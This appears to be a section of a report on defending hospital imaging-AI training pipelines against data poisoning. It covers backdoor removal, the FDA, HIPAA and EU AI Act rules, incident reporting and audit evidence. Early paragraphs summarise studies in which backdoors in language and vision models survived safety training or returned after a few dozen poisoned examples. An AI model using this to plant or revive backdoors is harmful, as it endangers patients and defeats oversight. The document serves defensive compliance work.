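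Some methods work better than others when the poisoning is only partly known. SSD weakens the parts of a model most closely tied to the known bad records. It removed a simple patch backdoor when researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The method in *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) nearly eliminated trigger attacks without using the original training data. But it needs sample images with the suspected kind of corruption, which a hospital won't have if it doesn't know what the attacker did.

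Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes removes backdoors too. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), further training on harmless data removed backdoors from language models, even though the data didn't contain the triggers. But the paper also cites earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which safety training did not fully remove backdoors.

A backdoor that seems to be gone may also return. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that an attacker could reactivate the backdoor after most of the existing removal methods it tested. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success in models treated with two older methods. Models treated with the paper's own method resisted longer.

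A hospital could accidentally cause such a relapse if it applied unlearning to the model but kept updating it from a dataset that still contained poisoned records. Unlearning is therefore best used only when no trustworthy earlier model is available, as a stopgap while the team rebuilds and retrains.

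## What regulators and auditors ask for

Whether a hospital must prove that its training data are sound depends mostly on what it does with the model. If the radiograph network sells its classifier, it becomes a device manufacturer, and regulators can examine how it built the product. If it uses the classifier only on its own patients, or only for research, much less of the law applies. Most of the rules concern the finished device, so regulators usually treat the pipeline as evidence of how the manufacturer made the device.

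| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | What it covers in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | In force since March 2023 | Software components, patching, security of the device and "related systems" |
| FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Threat modelling and security testing |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft since January 2025 | Data poisoning; data collection, processing and labelling |
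| HIPAA Security Rule | In force; revision delayed to at least July 2027 | Integrity of identifiable electronic records |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Apply to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Data preparation; measures against data poisoning |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force; revision proposed | Secure software development |
| *AI Data Security*, from the NSA, CISA and partners | Published May 2025, voluntary | Provenance, hashes, signatures, access |
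| NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | Published 2025, voluntary | Names for attacks and defences |

### The FDA's rules

Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants FDA authorisation for such a device must submit a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The company must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

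The section doesn't mention training data. The component list covers software in the product, so it would include the network's converter if the product used the same code to prepare live images, but not the label extractor, which never leaves the hospital.

The FDA's premarket cybersecurity guidance recommends a threat model that covers the whole system around the device, including related systems such as update servers. A server that trains each new version of the classifier has a similar role, but a manufacturer could argue that it is only a development tool. Manufacturers can avoid this dispute by including the training server in the threat model.

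The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance addresses the pipeline more directly. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document that covers a device's whole life. The draft lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices and recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, and how they kept the test data separate.

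This draft is not yet final. The FDA had it on its "B-list" of lower priorities for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. Even final guidance wouldn't be binding, but a manufacturer preparing a submission now would be unwise to ignore the draft, because it indicates what reviewers are likely to want.

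*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes final guidance on predetermined change control plans. Once the FDA accepts a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. If the plan covers retraining, an intruder who gains access to the pipeline after authorisation could affect a model version that the FDA never reviews individually. The manufacturer's own checks would then be the main safeguard, so the plan should include checks on data integrity as well as model accuracy.

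The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI and announced a discussion paper on the subject in August (FDA, 2026). According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the paper lists limited visibility into other companies' foundation models as a risk. It also discusses accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper is about models inside devices, but a hospital that uses a remote language model to label its training data has similarly limited visibility into that model.

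### HIPAA and the de-identification step

The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to protect electronic health information from improper alteration, assess risks and keep audit records, but it applies only to identifiable information. Once the radiograph network has properly de-identified its reports, the rule no longer covers the copies that the label extractor reads or the label table it produces. If the copies keep real dates, they generally still count as identifiable, and the rule still applies.

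Some of the rule's safeguards are also "addressable", which means that a hospital may use an alternative, or in some cases do without, if it documents a good reason. One of these safeguards is an electronic check that nobody has altered a record.

In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* lists the main changes. The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable safeguards. Hospitals would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their network, which would help an assessor find a forgotten research server. They would have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months and carry out a penetration test and a compliance audit every year.

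None of this is law yet. The proposal drew more than 4,700 comments, according to Mondaq's *HHS-OCR (Again) Delays Issuance Of Final HIPAA Privacy And Security Rules* (2026), and the department has moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, argues in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) that the delay gives regulators time to get the rule right but also has drawbacks.

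A different HIPAA rule became final in November 2026, and some people have described it as a security update. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) explains that it changes only the Privacy Rule, mainly patients' access to their records. A vendor who cites it as proof of compliance with new security requirements is mistaken.

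### The EU AI Act and the device rules

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which it calls data poisoning. Article 10 covers the origin of the data and its preparation, including labelling and cleaning. Providers must describe both in their technical documentation, along with their cybersecurity measures.

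An AI medical device is high-risk if it falls under the EU's device regulations and needs assessment by an outside body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the vast majority of AI devices, including diagnostic imaging software, meet both conditions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for products listed in Annex I, including these devices. It moved machinery out of the part of that annex where the Act applies in full, but left medical devices there. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

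Annex III covers emergency triage, so a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency could fall under both Annex I and Annex III. The omnibus specifies that such a product follows the assessment procedure in the device rules, but it gives no separate compliance date for products in both annexes, so a manufacturer should plan for the earlier of the two annexes' dates.

Devices already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The omnibus doesn't settle whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

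Until 2028, most of the requirements come from the Medical Device Regulation. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management and information security, and to protect it against unauthorised access, but it doesn't mention poisoned training data.

Manufacturers wanted to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone. In its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the industry association MedTech Europe (2026) objects to parallel obligations under two laws. The European Parliament and Council kept both sets of obligations but allowed the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where the device rules already give equivalent protection. Duties concerning data poisoning seem poorly suited to such limits, because the omnibus describes attacks by third parties as one of the AI-specific risks that the AI Act covers beyond product law.

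The date or the duties could still change. Taylor Wessing notes that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. The technical standards for high-risk systems are also late, which was one reason for the postponement. Assessors therefore have no settled European checklist for adequate protection against poisoning.

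### Models that hospitals build for themselves

Section 524B applies only when someone submits a device to the FDA, and a hospital that builds a classifier for its own patients may never do so. The classifier may still be covered by device law, because US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, but not software that analyses medical images. The hospital should get legal advice before assuming that the FDA's rules don't apply.

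The EU has an explicit exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The institution must still meet the general safety requirements, work under a suitable quality management system and explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It also can't transfer the device to another legal entity. If the radiograph network consists of separately owned hospitals, a classifier built by one and used by all might not qualify.

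The AI Act can also apply to in-house systems. The amended law, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone "putting into service" an AI system, and it defines that term to include a provider's own use. But a device under the in-house exemption doesn't need an outside assessment, so it seems to fall outside the high-risk category, and therefore outside Article 15, unless its use appears in Annex III.

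These rules apply even less to research. The AI Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as development work before a system goes into service. Privacy and security law still protects identifiable records, but no device regulator examines the pipeline. If a research dataset later becomes the basis of a clinical model, nobody may have kept the manifests, logs or approvals that a reviewer would want, and the team can't create trustworthy ones afterwards. A research group that might use its model on patients should keep these records from the start.

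### Whether the existing rules are enough

Abtahi and colleagues argue that current regulation is inadequate. They say the FDA's approach focuses on gradual loss of performance rather than deliberate attacks, and that neither the AI Act nor the Medical Device Regulation specifically requires adversarial testing (testing how well a system withstands attacks). They want regulators to require tests for resistance to poisoning before approval, monitoring for signs of poisoning afterwards, and a system for reporting suspected manipulation.

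An insider can poison a model built in-house by a hospital as easily as one built by a vendor, and hospitals usually have smaller security teams and do less testing than large vendors. This makes the lighter rules for in-house models harder to justify.

The paper's account of the law is incomplete. It refers to policies as of late 2025, but the FDA documents it cites date from 2017 to 2023, and it omits the January 2025 draft guidance that discusses data poisoning. Its reference for the AI Act is from 2023, before lawmakers adopted the final text. The paper is right that Article 15 doesn't prescribe a particular test, but the article does require measures against poisoning.

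General duties arguably cover this risk already, too. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality system rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. The standard requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in production and in the quality system, control their suppliers and protect the integrity of their records. These duties could reasonably apply to a label extractor that determines what a diagnostic model learns, and the label table is a record that needs protecting. The omnibus likewise lets manufacturers address AI-specific risks within their existing quality systems.

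For commercial devices, this case is fairly convincing, because a reviewer who asks about the pipeline has a legal basis for asking. But the duties are so general that a manufacturer could validate its label extractor once, file the report and still have no way to notice if someone changed a rule the following month. More specific guidance on evidence would help more than another general duty. The criticism by Abtahi and colleagues is stronger for in-house and research models, since often no outside reviewer looks at the pipeline.

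The EU could soon set more specific requirements. The European Health Data Space will open health records from all 27 EU countries to research, and the Commission has to adopt implementing measures for it by March 2027. Abtahi and colleagues want the measures to include adversarial testing and security certification for vendors.

### Voluntary guidance

*AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance published in May 2025 by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is the most useful official checklist for a training pipeline. The three main risks it covers are the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, which is a gradual change in the data a model receives. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, checking hashes, signing approved changes, restricting access and repeating the risk assessment regularly. They don't address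 medical data specifically, so a hospital has to add its own checks on labels and de-identification.

NIST's taxonomy has the narrower use of giving the hospital and the assessor the same names for attacks. This helps when a threat model lists only "data corruption" and nobody can tell whether that includes a backdoor. Neither document certifies anything, so a vendor's claim to be "NIST compliant" on data poisoning means little without supporting evidence.

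### Reporting an incident

When deciding if it must report a compromise, a hospital has to consider whether the intruder reached personal data, disrupted services or caused a device to harm someone. Data poisoning by itself does not trigger any of the main reporting duties.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA breach notification | Hospital | Unauthorised access to identifiable records, unless the risk of compromise is low | Patients within 60 days of discovery; the health department at the same time if 500 or more people are affected |
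| GDPR | Hospital | Unauthorised access to personal data, or their loss or alteration, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Medium-sized and large healthcare providers | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| FDA device reporting | Manufacturer; hospital | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also some malfunctions | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals |
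| EU device reporting | Manufacturer | A serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and public health threats |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, so hospitals should check the current figure.

In the earlier example of the 240 collapsed lungs relabelled as "no finding", HIPAA may not require a report in the United States if the intruder saw only properly de-identified data. In the EU, the same data would probably still be personal, because the hospital can link the research numbers to patients, and the GDPR counts unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach. If the classifier then missed a collapsed lung and a patient suffered serious harm, the device reporting rules could also apply. The reporting deadlines may pass before the team finishes rebuilding its data, so the first report will often have to describe a suspicion.

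### Questions for an assessor

A written policy shows what a hospital intended to do. The evidence below is harder to produce than a policy if nobody has secured the pipeline. The assessor should choose the image, date or software release to examine, because a team can prepare a perfect example in advance.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who can change the training set, directly or through another account? | An access map traced back from the dataset, and a failed attempt to write from an account that should be read-only |
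| Where did this image and its label come from? | The original scan and report, with a signed record for each step between them and the training set |
| Did the deployed model learn from the approved data? | A training record whose data hash matches the signed manifest, with the signing key held outside the pipeline |
| Who approved the last change to a labelling rule or prompt? | A second person's approval, with a count of the labels that changed |
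| Did the pipeline ever install this malicious release? | Package lists with hashes for every run during the period when the release was available |
| Would anyone notice a few hundred altered labels? | The results of a drill in which somebody altered labels in a test copy without warning the team |
| Can the hospital rebuild the dataset? | A recent rebuild from the originals on a separate machine, with every difference explained |
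| What happens if the model becomes suspect tonight? | A named person who can withdraw it, a tested earlier version, and a list of reporting deadlines |
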